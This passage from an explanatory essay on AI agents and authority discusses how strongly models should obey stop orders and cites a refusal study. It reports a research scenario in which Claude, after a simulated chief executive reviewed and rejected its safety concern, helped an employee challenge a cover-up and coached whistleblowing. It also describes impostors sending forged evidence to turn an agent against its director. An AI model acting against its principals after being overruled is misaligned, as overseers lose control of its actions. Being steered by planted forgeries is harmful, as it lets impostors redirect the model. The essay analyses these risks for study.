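The models' reasoning was sensible, since a fixed code in plain text is as weak as any other safe word. But obeying a false order to stop usually leaves some work unfinished, while ignoring a real one may let a security breach continue. An order to stop should therefore need less proof than an order to pay. Stopping also shouldn't depend on the model's agreement, since the host can shut the agent down and cancel its permits. Azarm and colleagues ran each model only 40 times and used a single AI judge, so the exact refusal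 rates are uncertain.

A model may also disobey someone whose authority it accepts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a research scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, but a simulated Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached them on whistleblowing. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

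Many people would want an employee to do the same if the cover-up were real. But a model that acts on its own view of the evidence gives impostors another way to manipulate it. Instead of claiming to be the finance director, a thief could send the agent forged proof that the director is stealing, hoping it will stop following the director's orders. Permission checks would still keep the agent from moving money to the thief, but they might not keep it from sending accusations to the staff. OpenAI's rule against whistleblowing by models reduces this risk, but an agent that follows the rule may keep working for a director who really is stealing, as long as each payment is within the agent's limits.
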